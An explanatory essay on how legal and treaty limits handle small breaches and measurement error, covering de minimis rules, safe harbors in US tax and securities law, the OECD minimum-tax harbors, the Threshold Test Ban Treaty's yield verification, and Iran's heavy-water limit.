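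Intent matters most when someone aims just under the threshold every time. A company that overstated its income by 4.9 percent each year would always satisfy a rule that excused any error below 5 percent. The SEC's staff reason that managers who manipulate a figure presumably believe investors care about it, so the manipulation is evidence that the error is material. They add that even an immaterial error may breach the company's separate duty to keep its books accurate in reasonable detail.

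A single result rarely proves intent. Suppose the limit is 100 and the law excuses accidental breaches of up to 2 percent. A firm that aimed for 100 and accidentally landed on 101.5 looks the same as one that aimed for 101.5 and hit it. Ten periods of results would make the difference obvious, because an honest firm that is equally likely to land on either side of 100 will exceed the limit ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. But an authority that sees only one result from each firm has to look for plans or targets that the firm set beforehand.

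Accumulation rules have to define which breaches to add together. The American tax threshold resets every year, so a person with a modest income who underpays by $4,900 a year never reaches $5,000 but is $49,000 short after ten years. Only the penalties that depend on the taxpayer's conduct could apply. SAB 99 closes a similar gap by counting earlier errors. If a company with steady income overstates that income by 4 percent a year for five years, its accumulated profits are wrong by 20 percent of a year's income. SAB 99 also rejects the argument that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a company overstates its revenue, its accounts can mislead investors even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount.

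By contrast, Europe's former rules on small state subsidies used a moving window, counting all the small grants that a company had received in the current fiscal year and the two before it (European Commission, 2014). This prevented a company from collecting the full allowance at the end of one three-year period and again at the start of the next, as it could have under fixed periods. The European Commission (2021) also set criteria for counting linked companies as one, so that a group couldn't multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

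The 7 percent rule in trade law is a harder case, because a country can lose its exemption through the sales of other countries, which it doesn't control. Although this seems unfair to its exporters, producers in the importing country have to compete with all the dumped goods at once, and they would have no remedy if authorities considered each small supplier separately.

Rule 508 requires an attempt to comply that is reasonable as well as made in good faith, so a firm that keeps no records would fail it even if the firm never meant to exceed a limit. When the SEC's staff judge whether a company's books are accurate enough, they consider what a correction would cost. Leaving a known error in place is unlikely to be reasonable if the company could fix it cheaply, but the company does not have to spend large sums to correct small mistakes.

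Good faith can also excuse a breach that isn't small. Eubelius' *A narrower "safe harbour" for companies with low market shares* notes that the European Commission promises not to fine companies that assumed in good faith that they were below its market-share thresholds. Suppose two makers of oat milk have 8 percent of all milk sales but 40 percent of oat milk sales. If they honestly believed the relevant market was all milk, they could avoid a fine even if the Commission decided it was only oat milk. They were unsure how the market would be defined, just as a developer can be unsure how to count training compute when the rule is unclear. Leniency is fair if the definition really was open, but companies have an obvious reason to believe the market is the wider one, because their share of it is smaller.

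### Whether a de minimis rule only moves the line

If the law sets a limit of 100 but excuses everything up to 102, one can argue that the real limit is 102 and that the legislature should have written that number. A firm at 102.1 can then complain that its excess over 102 is as trivial as an excess of 0.1 over 100. The European notice adds 2 percentage points to a threshold of 10 percent, and companies with 12.1 percent can make the same complaint.

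How much this argument matters in practice depends on whether people change what they aim for. Suppose the limit is 100 and 1,000 firms aim for 95, with results that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. About 48 firms will exceed 100, but only about 10 will exceed 102, so a rule that ignores breaches of up to 2 percent spares the authority about 38 trivial cases. If the firms respond by aiming for 97, about 48 will exceed 102. The authority will then have as many cases as it had without the rule, and the number of firms above 100 will have risen from about 48 to 159. Some of the German drivers described earlier adjusted to a published margin in this way.

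The best reply is that a de minimis rule with conditions moves the line only for accidents. If the limit is 100, a firm that aims for 95, takes reasonable care and still lands on 101 is excused, but a firm that aims for 101 is not, so firms still have to plan for a limit of 100. A plain limit of 102 would allow both. Crossing 100 can also still have consequences under a de minimis rule, as when a taxpayer escapes the penalty but owes the missing tax.

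This reply doesn't help the firm at 102.1, but a gradual penalty would. If the American tax penalty applied only to the part of an understatement above the threshold, the taxpayer who was short by $10,100 would pay a penalty of $20 instead of $2,020.

Conditions also make a rule harder to apply, because they replace a number that anyone can check with a judgment about conduct. Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* complains that SAB 99 clouded the meaning of materiality by rejecting every bright line, and that the new test would be cumbersome. The law firm Akin Gump later warned that it had become dangerous for companies to rely on numerical thresholds alone, since courts were likely to consider all the circumstances. An authority that needs quick verdicts, or can't investigate what people intended, may do better with an unconditional allowance. It should then make the allowance small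 enough that it can accept everyone using all of it every time.

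## Safe harbors in tax and securities law

A safe harbor gives people advance certainty that the authorities will treat them as compliant, and they will usually accept a simpler but stricter test to get it. A de minimis rule, by contrast, helps people who have already crossed a limit by a small amount.

Suppose a law sets a limit of 100, but a firm needs three months to work out its exact figure. The authority therefore offers a safe harbor under which any firm that scores 90 or less on a one-page calculation counts as compliant. A firm that scores 85 can stop there, even if the full calculation would have come to 101. A firm that scores 95 must do the full calculation, and it complies if the result is 100 or less.

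A tolerance, by contrast, applies to values beyond the limit. A firm that relies on one is in breach and depends on the authority's leniency, while the firm that scored 85 has a legal guarantee.

A safe harbor also differs from a rebuttable presumption. If a low score only created a presumption of compliance, the authority could still do the full calculation, get 101 and bring a case. A provider can likewise rebut the EU's presumption about training compute. With a safe harbor, the authority can dispute whether the firm scored 85, but not whether a firm with that score complied. Cauble's *Safe Harbors in Tax Law* (2015) treats both devices as hybrids of precise rules and broad standards such as "reasonable care".

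The label "safe harbor" does not reliably show which device a law contains. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, points out that the US Congress almost never calls a provision a safe harbor, although the term is common in American law. Judges and agencies often add the term later.

### Paying tax before the year is over

Americans whose employers don't withhold enough income tax must pay the rest in installments during the year, before they know what they will earn. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure by individual to pay estimated income tax*, anyone who pays too little owes a charge that works like interest on the shortfall. To avoid it, a taxpayer must pay at least 90 percent of this year's tax or 100 percent of last year's, whichever is less. For people whose income last year exceeded $150,000, the second figure is 110 percent.

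For example, a consultant who earned $200,000 and owed $40,000 in tax last year might owe $100,000 this year. The 90 percent test would require $90,000 in installments, but the test based on last year's tax requires only $44,000, or $11,000 a quarter. The consultant can pay that and settle the remaining $56,000 after the year ends, with no charge for underpayment.

The 90 percent test is a tolerance for bad forecasts, because it excuses a shortfall from the tax actually owed. The test based on last year's tax is a safe harbor that requires no forecast, because the taxpayer can read the number off an old tax return. Unlike most safe harbors, it is laxer than the ordinary test for anyone whose income is rising quickly. The government loses little by this, because the consultant still owes the whole $100,000 and only gets more time to pay it.

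### Prices inside a corporate group

A multinational group can move profit to a low-tax country by choosing the prices its subsidiaries charge each other. Tax authorities therefore require an "arm's-length" price, the one that independent companies would have agreed on. There is rarely a single such price. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR § 1.482–1* (2015), the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) compares the group with independent companies and derives a range from their results, often the interquartile range (the middle half). If the group's result is inside the range, the IRS makes no adjustment.

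In the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.482-5(e) Example 3*, an American subsidiary should earn between $15,500 and $30,000 a year, based on the results of independent distributors. It reports an average loss of $10,000, so the IRS may raise its taxable income. An average within the range would be safe. When the IRS uses an interquartile range, it ordinarily adjusts a result outside the range to the median, not to the nearest edge. If the median were $22,000, a subsidiary that averaged $15,400, which is $100 below the range, could face an adjustment of $6,600.

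The range works as a safe harbor, but a result outside it creates a rebuttable presumption against the taxpayer under guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates tax rules among governments. According to the OECD's *TPG2022 Chapter III paragraph 3.61* (2022), the taxpayer can try to show that the correct range is different from the one the tax authority used. If that fails, the authority adjusts the result to a point it chooses within the range.

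This safe harbor offers less certainty than one based on last year's tax bill, because its edges are estimates. A corporate group and a tax authority that choose different companies for comparison will get different ranges. An interquartile range is also strict, because about a quarter of the independent companies fall below it even though their prices are at arm's length by definition.

### Share buybacks

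A company that buys its own shares can push up their price, and doing so to mislead investors is market manipulation. Because intent is hard to prove or disprove, the SEC created Rule 10b-18, which protects buybacks from liability for manipulation if they meet certain conditions. In outline, the company must use one broker a day, stay out of the market at the opening and near the close, pay no more than independent buyers, and keep its purchases within a volume limit.

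The volume condition limits a company's purchases on any day to 25 percent of the average daily trading volume. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.10b–18* (2022) defines this as the average over the four calendar weeks before the week of the purchase. If the company's shares traded at an average of 2 million a day over that period, it can buy 500,000 a day. The SEC wanted to stop companies from dominating the market in their own shares, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Issuer Stock Repurchase Amendments*. Because the condition uses past trading volume, the company knows its limit before the market opens. But on a quiet day when only 600,000 shares changed hands, it could account for 83 percent of the trading and still satisfy the condition.

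Mayer Brown's *What's the Deal?* (2020) explains that a company that misses any one condition loses the harbor for all its purchases that day. If the limit were 500,000 shares, a company that bought 510,000 would lose protection for all of them, not only the excess 10,000. The exposure is limited, however, because the rule creates no presumption that purchases outside the harbor are manipulative. Companies must report their buybacks publicly whether or not they met the conditions.

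### The 15 percent global minimum tax

Under a 2021 international agreement, multinational groups with more than €750 million in annual turnover should pay tax of at least 15 percent on their profits in each country where they operate. If a group's effective rate in a country is lower, governments can collect a "top-up tax" on the difference.

Calculating the effective rate is laborious. Schanz (2023), in *Reducing complexity and compliance costs*, writes that the rules effectively require a third accounting system, on top of those for investors and for national taxes. For example, the treatment of a dividend can depend on how large a stake the company held and for how long, but companies often record only the total dividends they received. Most of this work raises no tax revenue, because groups and tax authorities expect rates above 15 percent in most countries.

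The OECD's *Safe Harbours and Penalty Relief* (2022) therefore introduced a temporary shortcut. For each country, a group divides the income tax expense in its financial accounts, after a few deductions, by the profit in a country-by-country report that it generally has to prepare anyway. If the resulting rate is high enough, the top-up tax for that country is zero. A group can also qualify if its revenue in the country is below €10 million and its profit there is below €1 million, or if its profit there is no larger than an allowance based on its local payroll and physical assets.

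Suppose a group reports €100 million in profit and €16.5 million in tax in one country, a simplified rate of 16.5 percent. The table shows the result if these figures stay the same every year. The last column uses the earlier guard-band formula for a 5 percent risk.

| Years beginning in | Rate required | Result at 16.5% | Margin above 15% | Standard uncertainty the margin would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
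| 2023 and 2024 | 15% | Passes | None | None |
| 2025 | 16% | Passes | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| 2026 and 2027 | 17% | Fails | 2 points | 1.2 points |

If the group fails the test in 2026, it has to do the full calculation, which may still show that it owes nothing. Suppose the calculation adjusts the profit to €105 million and the tax to €15.2 million, a rate of 14.48 percent. If the allowance for payroll and assets is €25 million, the group owes the missing 0.52 percent on the other €80 million, or about €420,000. In 2024 and 2025 the harbor would have reduced that bill to zero. If the full calculation had instead given a rate of 15.6 percent, the group would have paid only for the accountants.

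### How far the rising rate is a guard band

The margin is a form of guarded acceptance, because the group must exceed the legal minimum by a set amount before it can rely on the simplified calculation. The OECD similarly lists "a buffer on ETR" (the effective tax rate) among the safeguards against unreliable data. With the threshold at 17 percent, the margin would limit the risk of wrongly excusing a borderline group to 5 percent if the simplified rate typically differed from the full one by about 1.2 percentage points.

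But a margin sized to measurement error should be widest at the start, when companies are still building their systems, and this one was zero for the first two years. The calculation did not become less accurate in 2025 or 2026. The steps are better explained as a gradual withdrawal of temporary relief, much as the EU gave car makers a larger emissions allowance at first and then reduced it.

The bell curve may also be a poor model for the error. Much of the difference between the two rates comes from definitions, such as which income counts, and can recur in the same direction every year. The OECD argues that these differences generally go both ways and so do not undermine the system as a whole. That claim concerns the average over many groups, so an individual group's simplified rate could still be too high every year.

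Since 2025 the margin has therefore worked as a guard band, though governments seem to have chosen its width mainly for other reasons. A rough choice was acceptable because a group that fails the safe-harbor test goes on to a better measurement, as in ISO's two-stage procedure. A margin that is too wide therefore creates unnecessary paperwork but no false findings of violation.

### What changed in January 2026

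The temporary harbor was due to cover years beginning by the end of 2026. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) extended it by a year and kept the required rate at 17 percent for 2027. It also created a permanent harbor, generally available from 2027 and in some cases from 2026, that uses a more careful calculation and requires a rate of only 15 percent. Groups can choose between the two while both exist.

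The more careful calculation removes dividends and gains on shareholdings that the full rules exclude. Suppose a group makes a profit of €100 million in a country, including €20 million of such dividends, and pays €14 million in tax. If the old calculation includes the dividends, the rate is 14 percent and the group fails. Under the new calculation, the rate is 14 / 80, or 17.5 percent, and the group passes. In this case, the better measurement helps the group more than removing the old margin would have.

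In 2027, the cruder test will require 17 percent and the finer one 15 percent. This difference is the best evidence that the margin compensates for a crude calculation, whatever the reason for its earlier increases. The permanent harbor is still a simplification but has no margin, so it relies on detailed rules against manipulation.

The new permanent harbor also allows groups to return under certain conditions after a year in which they did not use it. Under the temporary harbor, a group that is subject to the minimum tax but does not use the harbor for a country in one year can never use it for that country again. The OECD planned to replace the temporary harbor's other two tests by mid-2026, but the guidance listed through September on its *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* page includes no replacement for either.

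Other parts of the package are called safe harbors but work as exemptions. One covers tax incentives tied to real activity, such as a credit for research spending. If a group earns €100 million and a €3 million credit cuts its tax from €15 million to €12 million, its rate falls to 12 percent. The harbor lets the group add the credit back to its tax, up to a cap of 5.5 percent of its payroll or its depreciation in the country, whichever is greater. With a payroll of €60 million, the cap is €3.3 million, so the rate returns to 15 percent and the group owes no top-up tax.

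Another safe harbor exempts groups from the two main international top-up taxes if their parent company is in a country whose tax system ensures a minimum level of tax at home and abroad. Countries can still charge those groups a domestic top-up tax on local profits. Unlike the temporary harbor, which is meant to predict the result of the full calculation, these exemptions remove tax that would be due under it. The participating governments have promised to review the effects by 2029.

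### Safe harbors and sure shipwrecks

*Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), by the legal scholar Susan Morse, contrasts a safe harbor with its opposite, a rule that makes specified conduct certainly unlawful and leaves the legality of all other conduct open. A review, *Convergence versus bunching* (2015), highlights the main claim, that the two kinds of rule create different incentives.

Suppose the law forbids lobbyists to give officials "excessive" hospitality, and nobody knows exactly what that means. One cautious lobbyist spends $6 on an official's lunch, another spends $14 and a third spends $60. The government then announces that it will never question spending up to $10. The first lobbyist can now safely spend $4 more, and the second can remove all risk by spending $4 less, so both have reason to move to $10. The third may keep spending $60 if that seems worth the risk.

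Now suppose the government instead announces that anything above $50 is illegal. The third lobbyist has a strong reason to drop to $50. The other two gain no certainty and have no clear reason to change, unless they take the announcement as a hint that $50 is acceptable. A sure shipwreck therefore mainly moves people down to the line, whereas a safe harbor also draws people up to it.

A legislature can combine a safe harbor with a sure shipwreck. In the earlier laboratory example, where the limit is 100 and the standard uncertainty is 5, it could make readings up to 91.8 a safe harbor and readings above 108.2 a sure shipwreck. Cases between those figures would go to a fuller inquiry.

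### When people treat the harbor as the rule

Many people behave as if anything outside a safe harbor were forbidden. *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) reports that when Morse worked as a tax lawyer, clients adjusted the terms of mergers to fit inside a harbor even though the law did not require it.

The clearest example comes from Texas, where the state education agency told school districts in 2004 that it would not flag their special education numbers for audit if no more than 8.5 percent of students received it. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 percent. Other changes may have contributed, but it is hard to explain why the share settled so close to 8.5 percent unless districts were aiming for that number. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

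The districts avoided audits, but children who might have needed help were harmed. In *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, Morse (2025) calls this collateral harm and argues that it is especially likely when an intermediary applies the harbor to other people. An intermediary saves money by checking one number, avoids the risk of a dispute, and may protect its more powerful members over weaker ones. When the US government offered colleges a safe harbor if women made up a similar share of their athletes and their students, some colleges met it by cutting men's teams. They tended to cut wrestling and gymnastics, and according to Morse, none cut football.

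Safe harbors cause the same problem in hiring. An American employer who checks a new worker in the government's E-Verify database faces no penalty if the worker turns out to be ineligible to work. The law lets workers prove their status in other ways, but an employer who relies only on the database may turn away an eligible worker because the database has their name misspelled.

### Whether safe harbors favor the well advised

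Critics object that safe harbors mostly help people with good advisers, who know the harbor exists and can arrange their affairs to fit it. The consultant with a $100,000 tax bill can keep $46,000 for months longer than the 90 percent test would allow, but only if someone has explained the alternative. Well-advised parties can also use a harbor's precise limits to get as close as possible to conduct the law is meant to prevent. Cauble's *Protective Tax Elections* finds a similar pattern in fallback choices on a tax return, which take effect if the taxpayer's main position fails. These choices can trap people who don't know about them and encourage better-informed taxpayers to take more aggressive positions.

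Vague standards also favor those who can pay for advice, perhaps more than safe harbors do. A large company can pay lawyers for an opinion on what "excessive" or "manipulative" means, while a small one has to guess. A harbor that depends on a number from last year's tax return costs little to use for anyone who has heard of it. This argument is weaker for transfer pricing, where a company may need economists to find out whether it is inside the range. It also doesn't apply to the Texas students, who had no say in whether their districts used the harbor.

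Lawmakers can also set stricter terms for parties that need less help. American tax law does this by requiring 110 percent of last year's tax from people with higher incomes. It is stricter still with large companies, broadly those that had at least $1 million of taxable income in any of the previous three years. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure by corporation to pay estimated income tax*, they must pay 100 percent of the current year's tax in installments and can use last year's figure only for the first one. If such a company owed $20 million last year and will owe $40 million this year, it can pay $5 million in the first quarter instead of $10 million, but must then pay $15 million in the second quarter to catch up.

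## Treaty limits that states can only measure roughly

A court can settle a disputed speeding ticket, but there is often nobody to settle one government's accusation that another has broken a treaty, because international courts generally hear a case only if the states involved have agreed to it. Each government applies its own decision rule to its own measurements and chooses whether to accuse the other. The accused state usually controls the site where others could take better measurements.

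The best-documented example is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT or about ten Hiroshima bombs. For most of the next 16 years, American officials had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from far outside the country, and they often described the error in their estimates as a factor of two.

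### How the cap came to be 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons had little to do with how well states could measure nuclear tests. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the two delegations left the limit blank in the draft for President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev to fill in at their summit. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. In Moscow, Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower.

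Foreign seismic stations could monitor any of the three levels. The highest interfered least with American weapons programs. It also ended a Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test at a remote Arctic site. The limit did not take effect until 1976. Before then, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the cap and assumed that the Soviet Union did the same. A modest breach after 1976 therefore seemed less valuable to either side than it would have been earlier.

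Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit.

### Turning a seismic wave into a yield

An underground explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, and stations around the world record the waves. Seismologists measure the height of the first waves to arrive, correct for distance, and take a logarithm to get the seismic magnitude, M. They then convert M into the explosive yield, q, in kilotons, using

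M = A + B log q + bias correction

where A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The American values came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The correction is needed because some rock transmits seismic waves better than other rock. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly. The same explosion therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. American scientists had known about this kind of error since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the formula used for Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

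Some of the remaining error was random and varied from one test to the next. The rest came from any mistake in the bias correction, which would shift every estimate from the same site in the same direction. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most of the uncertainty near 150 kilotons came from the bias correction, because nobody had calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield.

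### Where a finding of violation would begin

In seismology, a "factor of two" normally covers 95 cases in 100. Guarded rejection at the 5 percent level then multiplies the limit by 1.79, as in the earlier example, so the enforcer finds a violation only if the estimate exceeds about 268 kilotons.

In 1974, however, officials said the factor of two covered 90 cases in 100. That leaves 5 percent at each end, so the same rule puts the line at exactly 300 kilotons. The later convention moved the line by 32 kilotons without any improvement in the instruments.

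The table uses the Office of Technology Assessment's uncertainty factors at the 95 percent level. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Estimate needed for a violation (kt) | True yield that would be caught 95 times in 100 (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-arriving waves only, uncalibrated site | 2 | 268 | 480 |
| Several types of wave combined | 1.5 | 211 | 296 |
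| Calibrated site, or measurement at the site | 1.3 | 187 | 233 |

The improvement in the second row comes mostly from averaging. If three methods are each uncertain by a factor of two and their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 2 raised to the power 1/√3, or about 1.5. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all three methods share, which is why the third row requires calibration.

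The same study compares the 150-kiloton cap with a speed limit of 55 mph. An estimate of 160 kilotons is like a reading of 58.7 mph, for which nobody gets a ticket. It would take an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had likely occurred. That range suits an uncertainty factor of 1.3. With a factor of two, the estimate for a legal test at exactly 150 kilotons would exceed 185 kilotons more than a quarter of the time.

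Repeated testing also makes false findings of violation more likely. The Soviet Union conducted about 20 explosions a year. If all of them had been exactly at the cap, with independent measurement errors, even a threshold of 268 kilotons would have produced about one false finding a year. Most tests were smaller, so the real risk was lower.

### One or two slight breaches a year

Weapon designers cannot predict exactly how large an explosion will be. In spring 1974 the Soviet side suggested an understanding about mistakes, and the two governments agreed on its wording over the next two years. The understanding, given in full in the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, was that both sides would make every effort to comply, but that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". Such breaches would still be a cause for concern,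 and either side could ask for consultations.

The understanding, which Americans nicknamed the "whoops" clause, was a de minimis rule with conditions on number, size and intent, though it never defined "slight". The United States added that it would check whether each breach was part of a general attempt to exceed the cap.

Designers still had to aim below the cap. Suppose actual yields scatter around the planned yield with a standard deviation of 10 percent. A country that planned 20 tests a year at 150 kilotons would exceed the cap in about ten of them. To exceed it in only one or two, the country would have to plan each test at about 131 kilotons.

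The understanding covered errors in predicting a yield, not errors in measuring one, but the other government saw only the measurement. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a test that accidentally reached 160 kilotons had a 7 percent chance of being measured above 268 kilotons, compared with 5 percent for a test at 150. Foreign seismologists could not tell the two apart, but the country that conducted the test could, so the clause depended on its willingness to admit a mistake. The right to consultations at least let the other side ask about a test before making a public accusation.

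### The American charge of "likely" violations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring center began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine write that the Carter administration protested privately and that the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. But the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

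Correcting for only half of a geological bias can leave a large error. Suppose the geology made a 150-kiloton test look like 300 kilotons. Because magnitude is logarithmic, halving the bias in magnitude divides the estimate by √2, which still leaves it at about 212 kilotons. With the same random scatter as before, about one such test in four would be estimated at more than 268 kilotons, instead of one in 20.

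From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The government's supporters saw the bias correction as an excuse. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid a confrontation, and that it made tests of about 300 kilotons count as legal. Within a year, according to Heritage, Soviet tests again appeared to reach about twice the cap.

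The Alaskan explosion had shown the need for a correction nine years before the treaty existed, though suspicion was understandable because the government changed its formula just when the formula was producing violations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that random error could explain all of them. The same methods put about as many American tests above the cap. Statistical studies, including one by the weapons laboratory at Livermore, concluded that the Soviet tests as a group fitted a limit of 150 kilotons. The pattern across hundreds of tests is stronger evidence than any single estimate because random errors largely cancel out.

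The two sides also disagreed about how easily the Soviet Union could cheat. The Defense Department told the Senate in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability," a yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or below, though the department's wording made a yield of 300 sound likely. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance was about 1 in 1,600 for two such tests in a row and about 1 in 64,000 for three.

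These odds are too reassuring for two reasons. First, a cheater could get a reading above 150 and still avoid a credible accusation. If only readings above 268 would support one, a 300-kiloton test would go unchallenged about 38 times in 100, and three in a row would go unchallenged about one time in 20. Second, the calculation treats the errors as independent, although the study attributed most of the uncertainty to a bias common to every test at the site. If that bias had made Soviet tests look small, it would have hidden all of them. According to the study, calibration would remove most of the bias, and a cheater could exploit it only if it worked in the cheater's favor. The United States had told Moscow that the bias probably did not favor the Soviets when it protested that their tests looked too large.

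U.S. administrations disagreed about whether a single undetected test would matter militarily. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor of two because they expected to detect any sustained program of illegal tests and thought an occasional one would bring little advantage. The Reagan administration argued that most Soviet long-range missile warheads were by then in the 500-kiloton range, so a test at 300 to 450 kilotons could be valuable. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests choosing a threshold where small breaches would not fall in a particularly sensitive range, which would make such disagreements less important.

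William Burns, who headed the US arms control agency, explained the charge in 1988 by saying that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "that is why we say that it is likely" the Soviets were violating the treaty. This reasoning matches guarded acceptance, in which doubt counts against the regulated party. No court could decide whether the treaty allowed doubt to be used this way. In its February 1990 report, the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the cap.

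Van der Vink and Paine believe that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Neither man was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. But they cite a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed long discussions of measurement methods because these slowed progress toward a ban.

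### Access in exchange for a narrower margin

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet explosions at the test site with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

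The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. Under the 5 percent rule, that would lower the yield treated as a violation from 268 kilotons to 187. In return, the host country had to announce each test in advance and admit foreign personnel and their equipment.

Analysts still needed judgment to estimate a bomb's yield from measurements taken near it. At about 150 kilotons, a mistake of one meter in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which time window of data analysts use. For a 62-kiloton American explosion in granite, one window gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A slightly narrower window gave an average of 60, but analysts needed experience with that kind of rock to know which window to use.

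Seismic measurements could have been about as accurate with less intrusion. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a few calibration explosions and better analysis would also bring the factor to about 1.3, and that seismic stations, unlike CORRTEX, could help detect secret tests. Later evidence supported the accuracy estimate. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions, and a Norwegian station had recorded suitable waves from four of the more recent ones. All four fitted a factor of 1.3, although four is a very small sample.

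The United States did not always accept the access it could get. In 1987 members of Congress proposed placing 12 American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government appeared willing. The White House rejected the plan while criticizing seismologists for having no data from Soviet soil. A government has less reason to reduce doubt about another country's compliance when it benefits politically from that doubt.

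In 1988 the two countries tried CORRTEX at each other's test sites. At the American test, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, it gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton cap. American officials said that the true yield was clearly below 150, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140. CORRTEX would give a reading of 163 or more for a test at exactly 150 about a quarter of the time, so the readings were weak evidence of a breach. The Americans also knew far more about their own bomb than they could learn from the CORRTEX cable. Soviet officials had the same advantage with their own tests, but could not convince Washington that their yields were within the limit.

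In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol. According to FAS, its main terms were on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, on-site inspection of those above 35 kilotons, and seismic monitoring. Both thresholds were far below the 150-kiloton cap, so inspectors would be present even at tests planned to stay well under it. But the thresholds depended on planned yield, which only the testing country knew, so other ways of detecting large tests were still needed.

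The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test seven weeks earlier, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

### Iran's heavy water

A government used its discretion to make accusations on weak evidence in the Soviet case, while in 2016 governments chose not to call an acknowledged excess a violation.

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers covered heavy water, which some reactors use to produce plutonium as well as power. The limit in *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), is loosely worded. Iran had to offer for export any heavy water beyond its needs, which "are estimated to be 130 metric tonnes" until its redesigned reactor was ready. The annex's limit on uranium enrichment does not refer to needs. Two days before the deal took effect, the parties' Joint Commission (2016) made the heavy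 water figure firmer by requiring Iran to send anything above 130 tonnes abroad.

On 17 February 2016, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had 130.9 tonnes of heavy water, above the 130-tonne limit in the 2015 nuclear deal. SBS reported that Iran had shipped out 20 tonnes by 24 February. A US official quoted by Rudaw said the excess had been brief, less than one ton and not hidden.

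The second excess was smaller but followed a warning. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records a stock of 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. On 2 November the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, expressed concern to Iran's vice-president. Six days later the stock was 130.1 tonnes. The next day Iran announced that it would ship 5 tonnes abroad, and it later raised the amount to 11. According to a follow-up IAEA report, inspectors verified the 11 tonnes at their destination on 6 December.

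The excess of 0.1 tonnes was less than 0.1 percent of the limit. If the inspectors' standard uncertainty was even 0.5 percent, a reading of 130.1 tonnes would make it only slightly more likely than not that Iran had exceeded 130. Nobody needed to argue about measurement error, because Iran acknowledged and corrected the excess. In a briefing reproduced in Iran Watch's *State Department Spokeperson Mark Toner Addresses Iran Exceeding Heavy Water Limit* (2016), Toner agreed that Iran had exceeded its allowance but would not say whether this was a "formal violation". Reuters (2016) called the figure a soft limit. JURIST's *IAEA* (2016) reports that Amano told the IAEA's board such situations should be avoided in future "to maintain international confidence".

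The parties had thus created an informal tolerance, which let them protect an agreement they valued from a dispute over 100 kilograms. But they had not said how large an excess they would accept, or promised to keep accepting one. The second breach also came days after a warning, which makes it harder to excuse as an accident.

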